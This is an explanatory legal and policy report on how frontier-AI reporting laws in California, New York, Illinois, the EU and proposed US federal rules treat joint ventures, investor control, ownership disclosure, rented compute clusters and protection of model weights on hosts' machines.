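Illinois modelled much of its law on California's and New York's, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, but it changed the definition of a frontier developer. The Illinois Senate's engrossed version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. It sets no separate condition on how much computing power the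 person used. The bill defines a person to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert, as New York's law does.

This closes most of the gap. A trained a model that took 1.1×10^26 operations, so A is a frontier developer, even though B ran nearly half of those operations. A could still argue that "using computing power" refers to its own 6×10^25, but that argument is weaker without the words "the person has used."

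The more likely problem in Illinois is duplicate reporting, which is still better than no reporting. A trained the model, B may have trained part of it, and the venture may have initiated the training, so all three could count as developers and owe reports. The definitions don't put any one of them in charge.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) similarly defines a frontier developer as an "entity" that has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. Again, there is no separate condition on the entity's own computing. The bill's definitions don't explain what an entity is. An incorporated venture surely qualifies, but a joint venture that exists only by contract might not.

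The bill also raises the problem of divided totals for spending. As with computing power, the result depends on whether the law treats the venture or its partners as the developer. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Suppose the venture's model cost $1.5 billion and the partners paid in proportion to their ownership. A would have spent $600 million and B $900 million, so neither would reach $1 billion through this project alone. If the venture were the developer and paid for the model itself, the full $1.5 billion would count.

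The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced. If Congress passed it and displaced the state reporting duties, New York's and Illinois's wording on groups acting in concert could lose much of its effect, and how the law treated contractual ventures would depend on what "entity" means.

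### Official guidance so far

The Commission's consortium example is the most direct official guidance on joint development. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act. The department doesn't appear to have proposed any yet, but its rules could name a default reporter for jointly trained models, such as the company that directs the training, or let partners nominate one.

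The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so no enforcement case can have settled the question there. California's law already applies, but it is unclear whether state officials have taken a position on joint training. Partners in New York have little time to wait for a rule, because a venture like the example would have to decide before the 1 January 2027 registration deadline whether to register in its own name, a partner's name or both.

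## When does an investor count as controlling a lab, and which owners must be named?

Whoever counts as the developer of a shared model has full reporting duties in California and New York only if its revenue and its affiliates' revenue together exceed $500 million. Whether an investor is an affiliate depends on whether it controls the lab.

### What an affiliate adds

Under both states' reporting rules, affiliates matter only for this revenue test. The sections on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents never mention affiliates, so a developer doesn't have to report on an affiliate's models. Suppose Company B had also trained its own chatbot with 3×10^25 operations. The example venture would not have to report on it, and neither would B, because the chatbot is below the threshold for a frontier model. If B had trained a second frontier model by itself, B would report on it as its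 developer.

An affiliate's revenue counts in full, so although B owns 60% of the venture, all $50 billion of the venture's revenue goes into the total. The table applies this rule to the example.

| Developer | Revenue that counts | Total | Large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The venture, controlled by B | The venture's and B's | $50.02 billion | Yes |
| Lab A, if it doesn't control the venture | A's | $300 million | No |
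| Lab A, if a contract gives it control of the venture | A's and the venture's | $320 million | No |
| The venture, if neither partner controls it | The venture's | $20 million | No |

B's revenue never counts toward A's because the two companies aren't affiliates. Each has power over the venture, but neither controls the other and nobody controls both. The last row could apply if the partners split the shares and board seats equally, so that each could block the other but neither could decide alone. In that case, a modest change in the contract would cut the countable revenue from $50.02 billion to $20 million. New York's wording on groups acting in concert might still cover the partners as a group.

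Lab A would have been a large frontier developer by itself under an earlier version of California's bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million as part of changes made to address opponents' concerns.

Both laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, which can differ from a company's financial year (Microsoft's starts in July). If B bought a majority of A's voting shares in March, B would become A's affiliate, but it isn't certain that B's revenue from the year before the purchase would count. The more natural reading is that it would, because the test covers a developer "together with its affiliates" and doesn't require them to have been affiliates when the revenue was earned.

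The affiliate test matters most for a young lab with few sales and a rich backer, and matters little for the biggest labs. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in the newsletter thezvi. That is nine times the threshold, without counting any investor's revenue.

### Control in American law

When a state law doesn't define control, the most likely source for a definition is federal securities law, because the state definitions of "affiliate" follow the one in the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405 almost word for word. Rule 405 also defines control, as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". The definition sets no ownership percentage and includes power that the holder has but doesn't use.

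Other definitions of control would give different answers. California's Corporations Code uses nearly the same test for most purposes, but for a few it requires more than half of the votes. In New York, the Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act. The department's cybersecurity regulation also defines control as the power to direct management and policies. The state insurance law it administers adds a presumption of control at 10% of the votes and excludes ordinary commercial contracts for goods and services. If the department used the insurance definition for the RAISE Act, many more voting shareholders would count as affiliates, but a cloud supplier with no shares would not.

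The hard cases involve shareholders with less than half the votes. Delaware's courts have the most experience with these cases because so many large American companies are incorporated in the state. Two of their best-known disputes concern Elon Musk at Tesla and Larry Ellison at Oracle.

Musk owned about 22% of Tesla when it bought SolarCity, a solar-panel company of which he was chairman, in 2016. In 2018 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, let shareholders sue over the purchase on the theory that Musk controlled Tesla. In 2024 the same court ruled in a challenge to Musk's pay package that Musk, with 21.9% of the votes, had controlled Tesla at least for that decision. It relied on his unusual power as chief executive, his personal ties to the directors who negotiated the package, and his influence over the process. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025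 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy, but it didn't decide whether Musk was a controller.

Ellison had a larger stake, about 28% of Oracle, and was its founder, executive chairman and chief technology officer. In 2016 Oracle bought NetSuite, a software company in which Ellison also held a large stake, for $9.3 billion. After a trial, the Court of Chancery found that Ellison did not control Oracle, either in general or for this purchase. He had stayed out of the negotiations, which a committee of independent directors ran. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in January 2025.

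So one court considered the man with the smaller stake a controller, although the man with the larger stake was not. But both men were insiders, and the argument for control in each case relied heavily on the man's role in running the company. An outside investor that holds a quarter of a lab's shares and employs none of its managers is less likely to count as a controller than either man.

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature narrowed the test for who counts as a controlling shareholder. In most disputes over deals with a controller, a shareholder now qualifies only if it has a majority of the votes, the right to choose most of the directors, or at least a third of the votes plus managerial authority that gives it power equivalent to a majority holder's. Musk's 22% stake in Tesla would be too small to meet this test.

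These rulings are only a rough guide to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They protect other shareholders from unfair deals, and a person can control a company for one deal without controlling it all year. The AI laws count a whole year's revenue, so a test of lasting control fits them better. The "large" category is meant to cover "well-resourced frontier developers", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. That aim could support a broad reading of control, but it would not cover every wealthy shareholder, because the legislature chose to count the revenue of affiliates and not of investors.

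### The UK's rulings on AI partnerships

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has examined investments in AI labs. It can review a deal as a merger even if the investor buys far less than half of the target. UK law recognises three levels of power. The lowest is *material influence*, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, which the CMA usually presumes when an investor has more than 25% of the votes. The next is de facto control, where the investor decides that policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest, normally a majority of the votes. Moving from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

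| Partnership | Decision | Finding on influence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No need to decide | Outside merger rules, because Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Outside merger rules |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Outside merger rules, because the level had not changed |

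Amazon's case was decided on the companies' size. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, the threshold at the time, and the two companies together didn't supply as much as a quarter of any relevant market. The ruling therefore gives no guidance on whether a $4 billion investment brings control.

The Google ruling is more useful. The CMA considered Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic, its loans to the company, its supply of computing power and its agreement to distribute Anthropic's models. It concluded that even together these did not give Google material influence. Control under Rule 405 requires more power than material influence does, so the same facts would be unlikely to make Google an affiliate in California.

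Microsoft's case took the longest. The CMA began gathering comments in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. Over the next 15 months, it found that Microsoft had held a high level of influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. But Microsoft did not decide OpenAI's commercial policy, and OpenAI had recently become less dependent on it for computing power. The CMA had no new merger to review because Microsoft's level of influence had not risen since 2019.

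"Material influence" is the weakest of the three levels under UK law, so it doesn't make Microsoft an affiliate under the American laws. The CMA decided only that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger, not that the partnership was harmless.

### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

After the CMA's ruling, in October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft had about 27%. Its stake had fallen to 25% by June 2026 and 24% by September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

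The foundation and Microsoft started with almost the same share of OpenAI, but the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Microsoft can do neither, so it can't use its shares to choose the people who direct OpenAI's management and policies.

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI are the better argument that it controls the lab. Under terms revised in April (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products normally ship first on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. Infobae reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 11% of Microsoft's sales.

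But a right to payment doesn't let Microsoft direct OpenAI, and the April terms loosened the ties between them. The licence is no longer exclusive, the revenue share is capped, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. On these facts, Microsoft probably isn't OpenAI's affiliate. Infobae, relaying TechCrunch, says Microsoft gave up "control" over OpenAI in October 2025, but it uses the word more loosely than the law does, since the CMA had found no legal control seven months earlier.

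Microsoft could count as controlling OpenAI if it had unpublished rights, such as a veto over OpenAI's budget or its choice of chief executive. That would have little effect on OpenAI's reporting, since OpenAI's own revenue is far above the $500 million threshold. It would matter much more for a start-up with the same contracts and $50 million in revenue.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates ownership from control even more sharply. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

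| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
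| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few matters only | No |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic. Amazon has 14.7% of the company's stock and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds notes that convert into shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%, but Amazon chose to keep an ownership cap that prevents this. Even at 23.8%, it would have no general vote, because a Class N share normally becomes a voting Class A share only when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

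Neither company can choose directors through these shares, so any argument that it controls Anthropic would have to be based on contracts. Both sell Anthropic large amounts of computing power. A supplier might gain control if a contract let it dictate which models Anthropic trained or released, but being able to raise prices or refuse a renewal is ordinary bargaining power.

The founders and the trust have much stronger claims to control. The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds the Class F share, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can therefore decide how 50.1% of the general vote is cast, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also owns ordinary shares that carry about 1.6% of the total votes. If all seven voted the same way, they would have roughly 61%.

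Yet the founders can't elect most of the board with their share of the votes. The trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that this power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. But according to the newsletter thezvi's close reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust would come to run the company only after enough founders had left.

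Under Delaware's 2025 definition, Anthropic could have two controllers, because Founder LLC has a majority of the general votes and the trust chooses most of the directors. Both would then be affiliates under the California and New York laws. Neither appears to have large revenue, so including them would add little to Anthropic's total revenue. The very large revenue of its two largest outside shareholders would not count toward that total.

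### New York's ownership statement

The affiliate test covers control, but New York's ownership statement can also reveal investors that don't control the lab. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a current statement and paid its share of the state's costs.

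A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only current owners of 50% or more.

The five-year rule can require a lab to name investors that have already sold their shares. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, held almost 8% of Anthropic until its bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024. If Anthropic had still been private on 1 January 2027, it would have had to name FTX, or the affiliate that held the shares, in its first statement.

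If OpenAI is still private when it files, it will have to name the foundation and Microsoft. It would also have to name SoftBank, which said it held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. If later share sales had cut that stake below 5%, SoftBank would be listed as a former owner. The list would not show who appoints the board, because the section requires owners' names but not their voting rights.

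A joint venture can fall under both thresholds. The 5% rule applies if the developer *or* its ultimate parent is private, and the 50% rule applies if either is public. Suppose B is publicly traded and the example venture is not. The venture must then list both A (40%) and B (60%) under the 5% rule, but only B under the 50% rule. The section doesn't give either rule priority, so the safe course is to file the longer list, which satisfies both.

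The Act doesn't define "beneficially own", so it is unclear whether indirect owners must be named. For example, an investment fund with 10% of B would have an indirect economic interest of 6% in the venture. Under federal securities rules, a beneficial owner is usually someone who can vote the shares or decide to sell them. The fund can do neither with B's shares in the venture, so it wouldn't have to be named under that definition, but a definition based on who ultimately profits would include it.

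Some changes require a new statement before the usual two years are up. The venture would have to file again if it transferred its model to A, and very probably also if B sold a 10% stake in the venture to a new investor.

A missing or false statement can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid costs. A full year of delay would cost $365,000, about what Anthropic took in every three minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the revenue figure The Tech Portal reports. The attorney general may be able to seek larger penalties, because the ownership statement seems to be one of the documents that New York's Act requires large frontier developers to transmit. Failing to transmit such a document carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

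Much of this information may stay out of public view. The New York State Senate's text requires the state's AI office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, but not their owners' names. However, the Act does not exempt ownership statements from New York's public-records law, as it does incident reports and internal risk summaries. A journalist could therefore request one, and the state would have to release it unless an ordinary exemption applied, such as the one for trade secrets.

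The department doesn't appear to have defined "control" or "beneficially own" in any rule. It might be able to ask for more information without such a rule, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The office could use the form to ask who appoints the directors or which investors hold vetoes, which would reveal more about control than a list of ownership percentages.

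### What a stock-market listing removes

Anthropic's listing came six weeks before New York's ownership rule takes effect. The next table shows which owners Anthropic would have named in its statement if it were still private, and which it has to name now.

| Holder | Interest in Anthropic | On the 5% list if private? | On the 50% list now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% of the stock, no general vote | Yes | No |
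| Google | 13.7% of the stock, no general vote | Yes | No |
| Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes, no share of profits | Only if votes alone are an "interest" | Only if votes alone are an "interest" |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors, no share of profits | Probably not | Probably not |

Anthropic has no owners to name if "interest" means an economic stake, and only one, a company its founders own, if votes count. The trust elects most of the board but would probably not be named on either reading.

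New York's legislators may have assumed that a listed company's owners are already public. That is largely true of Anthropic today. Its prospectus describes the share classes, names the members of Founder LLC and gives the stakes of Amazon and Google. But Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the prospectus doesn't individually name investors that hold less than 5% and aren't selling shares in the offering. Press reports put the investment firm ICONIQ Capital's stake at about $17 billion, but that is less than 5% of the company, so New York's private-company list wouldn't have included it either.

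Later securities filings could reveal less about ownership than the prospectus did. Federal rules require investors to report when they own more than 5% of a listed class of voting shares, and companies must name such holders in the documents they send to shareholders each year. Neither rule covers non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google could be missing from the standard ownership tables while together owning more than a quarter of Anthropic. Some of the information would still appear in Amazon's and Alphabet's own accounts, and Anthropic can continue to publish the stakes voluntarily.

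The missing ownership information matters little to safety regulators because Amazon and Google don't direct Anthropic's work. But it would make it harder for an official to find out which companies profit from several competing labs. A 5% disclosure rule for every large frontier developer, listed or not, would provide that information with little extra work, since the companies already have the figures.

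### Regulating the company instead of the model

Under the revenue test, whether the rules apply already depends partly on the company. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, proposed going much further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would apply frontier AI rules to companies that meet a company-level test, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whether or not a particular model passes a computing threshold.

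Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. A developer can improve a trained model's answers by letting it reason for longer, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Many risks also come from the company's conduct across all its models. Weak security could expose the weights of every model, and staff might give an unreleased system wide access to internal computers. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance, where regulators supervise a bank as an institution instead of approving its loans one by one. A high spending threshold would also spare start-ups and universities.

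Under this approach, if A and B in the example venture each passed the spending test, a regulator could impose duties without first deciding which of them "trained" the model. Each company would need a safety framework for its own work. A's would cover the tests and the release decision, and B's would cover security on the machines it runs.

Spending also measures resources better than revenue does. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a lab like this could train a frontier model and still have to file only the basic reports. Under a spending test, it would have to file the full set once it had spent enough.

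The most serious objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, estimated the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach relies on the most dangerous abilities appearing first at the companies that spend most. That has usually been true, but cheaper imitators have followed within months. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might later need additional rules. A computing threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't solve this problem either, because V3 used far fewer.

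A company test depends even more on the definition of control than the present laws do. Suppose company A spent $700 million a year on AI and a joint venture it partly owned spent another $400 million. A would pass a $1 billion threshold only if it controlled the venture, because only then would the venture's spending count toward A's total. Partners who wanted to avoid the rules could spread the work over several companies and make sure that none controlled another. The law could reduce this risk by counting each partner's equity share of a venture's spending toward that partner's total, even without control.

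Under a company test, regulators would still need reports on individual models. A framework describes how a lab intends to work, but customers and officials need results for the specific model they are using or reviewing. The most practical design would use a company test to decide who to supervise, and base each report's contents on the model it covers.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must look for definitions that outsiders can verify and that let companies know early whether the law will cover them. The definition of a large frontier developer depends on the term "affiliate", so the department could recommend a clear test for control as part of this work, even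 though "affiliate" is not one of the three terms it must review.

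## What must be disclosed about rented, shared and jointly owned compute?

In the example venture, Lab A trained on machines it rented and Company B trained on machines it owned. Each used a *cluster*, which is thousands of chips networked so they can work on one computation. To understand a cluster, an official would need to know who owns it, who operates it, and whose model runs on it.

Different companies often own, run and use the same data centre. SpaceX owns and runs the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but has rented all of its capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the property, power and day-to-day operation while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. One company may then own the building, another the chips, and a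 third may employ the staff on site.

| Rule | Who owns the cluster? | Who operates it? | Whose model runs on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York safety reports | Not required | Not required | The developer reports the model, but not where it trained |
| EU notification of a very large model | Not required | Not required | The provider reports the model and its total training compute |
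| US rule proposed in 2024 (never in force) | Required from whoever acquired, built or possessed a large cluster | Required only if the operator possessed the cluster | Required for training runs above 10^26 operations |
| US securities filings | Often, if the contract is large | Sometimes | Seldom |

California and New York use training compute only to decide which models and developers their laws cover. Neither state requires a list of clusters, and a transparency report doesn't have to include the amount of compute.

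The location of a cluster can still matter in New York, because the Act covers models developed even partly in the state. A lab that trained a model on a rented cluster near Buffalo would be covered even if it had no customers in New York. The ownership statement must give the address of each of the lab's offices in the state, but a rented data centre probably isn't an office.

### How the EU counts training compute

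The EU does ask for the amount of compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the notification may be due before training ends, because the two-week deadline can run from the day the provider foresees reaching 10^25 operations. For today's largest models, this will nearly always be the case. B's 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would pass 10^25 operations in under 12 days, and B would know this from its training plan.

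It makes no difference who owns the machines. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the count used to decide whether a model is general-purpose includes only the computing that directly updates the model's parameters. The count for systemic risk also includes any other computing meant to make the model more capable before release.

| Computing work | Counts toward the 10^25 threshold? |
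|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Earlier training of existing weights that the provider builds on | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Exploratory research, and data-generation experiments that fail | No |
| Training a separate reward model, which scores the main model's answers | No |
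| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Discarded samples are treated differently from failed experiments. If B generates 100 samples and the partners train on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, because B had to make 100 to find the 10. If the method doesn't work and the partners throw everything away, none of it counts. A bill for rented machines shows how many hours they ran but not why, so the provider needs records of what each job was for. Some in the industry objected to counting synthetic data at all, arguing that developers can't isolate the computing behind the part they finally use.

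The provider can estimate the total from chip records, as described earlier, or from the design of the model. For some large language models in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads) would take about 1.1×10^26 operations, as many as the example venture's model used. A's staff know the parameter and token counts, so they could check the total without seeing B's machine records. But the formula covers only training, so A would still have to ask B about any data B had generated.

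The 30% margin of error applies to both methods, and the provider should document its assumptions. With that margin, the actual compute could exceed the threshold even if the estimate is just below it. For example, an estimate of 8×10^24 operations could mean an actual figure between 5.6×10^24 and 1.04×10^25.

The AI Act also requires providers to document a model's training time and its known or estimated energy use, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. Of the two figures, energy use is the more likely to come from the data centre's operator, because the operator meters it. The documentation doesn't have to list the sites.

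### The American plan to register large clusters

The US federal government came closer than California, New York or the EU to requiring a list of clusters. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used Executive Order 14110 to direct the Commerce Department to collect reports on models and clusters. Companies developing powerful models had to report on their training, security and test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

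Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. A company would have had to notify the department every quarter if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal connections

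About 101,000 H100 chips would reach that peak. Commerce would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies were above either threshold at the time.

Commerce's proposed rule clearly covered a company that built or bought a large cluster, even if it never trained a model. This is the main difference from the state laws, which place no duties on a company that only hosts other companies' models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes the rule as applying to AI developers and the cloud companies that supply them.

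The proposal was less clear about tenants, because it didn't define "possession". The law firm Arnold & Porter treated the word as ownership in the headline of *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024). On that reading, a host would report the cluster, and its tenant would report only a training run above 10^26 operations. But possession normally covers more than ownership. A lab that leased a whole building for years and put its own staff inside could well have possessed the cluster, while a lab that only used the cluster remotely probably didn't.

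The proposal was more precise about model weights. It required Commerce to ask who owned them, who possessed them, and what physical and digital measures protected them. A lab that kept its weights on a host's machines would therefore have had to explain the arrangement. The proposal did not require Commerce to ask about a cluster's location or computing power, although the executive order required companies to report both, but Commerce could have added those questions.

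The best argument for such a register is that a large cluster is hard to hide and exists before the model does, so officials could learn who was able to train a frontier model months before its release. But a central list of sites and security measures would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. Commerce acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and planned to keep the reports confidential.

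The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as still unfinished in November 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. Commerce doesn't appear to have revived the rule since.

Nothing seems to have replaced it. Another proposal from 2024, which the briefing *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) describes, would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain large models. It would not have covered a domestic lab such as A. A chip export rule from January 2025 let cloud companies in many countries receive more chips if they met security standards and reported to the US government, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration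 abandoned that rule in May 2025. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft successor, also about chip exports, without giving a reason, as Business Today's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule on Global AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports.

### Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX

Investors get much more information about clusters than safety regulators do, and Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are an example. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Later agreements added capacity at a second site, Colossus II.

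The price of Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX rose quickly. SpaceX's prospectus in May listed payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. By October, Anthropic's prospectus gave a maximum of $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The monthly payment will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

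Anthropic may never pay most of the up to $120.5 billion that its SpaceX contracts could cost. Either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice once the initial commitment periods end in January and March 2027, so the contracts could end as early as late April and late June of that year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable. Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in the newsletter thezvi puts them at $111 billion, $110 billion and $31 billion respectively, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

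The exit clause is a financial risk for investors. It also matters for safety, because a lab that loses a host has to move its work quickly and make sure no copies of its weights are left behind.

SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) highlights a passage in SpaceX's prospectus showing that the company was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II while renting out capacity there. A lab that rents from a competitor in this way keeps its most valuable secret in that competitor's building. The two companies may have separated their machines well, but securities law doesn't require either to explain how.

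### Stargate and Hyperion

A venture's name reveals little about its data centres, as Stargate shows. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX announced it in January 2025 as a new company that would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. SoftBank was to be responsible for the finance and OpenAI for the operations.

At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Oracle operates the computing equipment and OpenAI uses it. An official who knew only that OpenAI "operates" Stargate might ask the wrong company about the physical security of the server rooms. Oracle's investors also got incomplete information. In September 2025, Oracle reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue, and the press, rather than Oracle, attributed about $300 billion of this to OpenAI.

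Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana has a clearer structure. In October 2025, Meta put the project into a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% and Meta 20%. The venture was to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and long-lasting equipment for power, cooling and networking. Meta manages construction and the property, and will rent the whole campus under leases that initially last four years. If it leaves within the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the campus's value, up to a limit.

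Meta doesn't consolidate the venture because it concluded that it lacks the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance. That power is the deciding test under the American rule for variable interest entities. The venture's debt therefore stays off Meta's balance sheet. Critics find this hard to accept because Meta is the manager and the only tenant, and guarantees part of the value.

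Safety reporting duties would be the same whichever side is right about the accounts. If Meta trains a frontier model at Hyperion, Meta is the frontier developer, even though it owns only a fifth of the site. The Blue Owl funds own most of the site but have no duties under the state laws, because they don't train models. A safety report that followed the accounts would leave out a data centre that only Meta uses.

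### What investors learn and safety regulators don't

Anthropic appeared in other companies' filings long before it published its own. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings that named it between 1 January and 17 July 2026, all by other companies or funds. In one, the data-centre company TeraWulf recorded a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a named site in Kentucky. A safety regulator would find these details useful, but no safety law requires anyone to report them.

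Coverage is uneven because each company decides what to disclose based on what matters to its own investors. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic leases, but in its filing it called the beneficiary only "a customer". SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue to "Customer B", which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic. CoreWeave, another computing supplier, announced its contract with Anthropic in a press release but did not name Anthropic in its filings.

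Financial regulators can also press companies to disclose more. In May 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its actual agreement with Anthropic. The California and New York offices that receive safety reports have no comparable process for reviewing a lab's contracts with its compute hosts.

Officials can still learn something from disclosures to investors. If each chip at Colossus 1 ran at half the peak speed of an H100, the site could reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11 days. An official could conclude that whoever rents the site could train a frontier model there, but not that anyone has done so. Companies also use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and they don't have to disclose which model used which site in either prospectuses or state safety reports.

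Labs notify the EU's AI Office of the total compute for each very large model but don't send it the contracts for that compute. The office therefore wouldn't learn from the notification that a host could end a lab's access in 90 days.

### Guarding model weights on a host's machines

A lab can encrypt its stored weights, but they must be decrypted for the chips to run the model. At that point, someone who controls the machine's basic software, or who can open the server, may be able to copy them. Newer chips offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted outside the processor and lets the tenant check remotely that nobody has altered the machine. This makes theft harder but doesn't rule it out. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that cheap equipment attached to a server's memory could be used to extract secret keys from processors with these protections.

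So the host and the lab have to share the work of protecting the weights, because a weakness on either side can expose them. The host normally controls the doors, the staff on site, the wiring and the lowest layers of software. The lab controls its user accounts, its encryption keys and the programs it runs.

New York law requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to describe in detail its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by internal or external parties. California requires frameworks to cover the same subject. The wording has no exception for rented machines, and a host's technician is an external party, so a framework that covered only the lab's own buildings would be incomplete. "Unreleased" most naturally describes the weights rather than the model, so the weights of a chatbot with millions of users are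 still unreleased if the lab has never let anyone download them.

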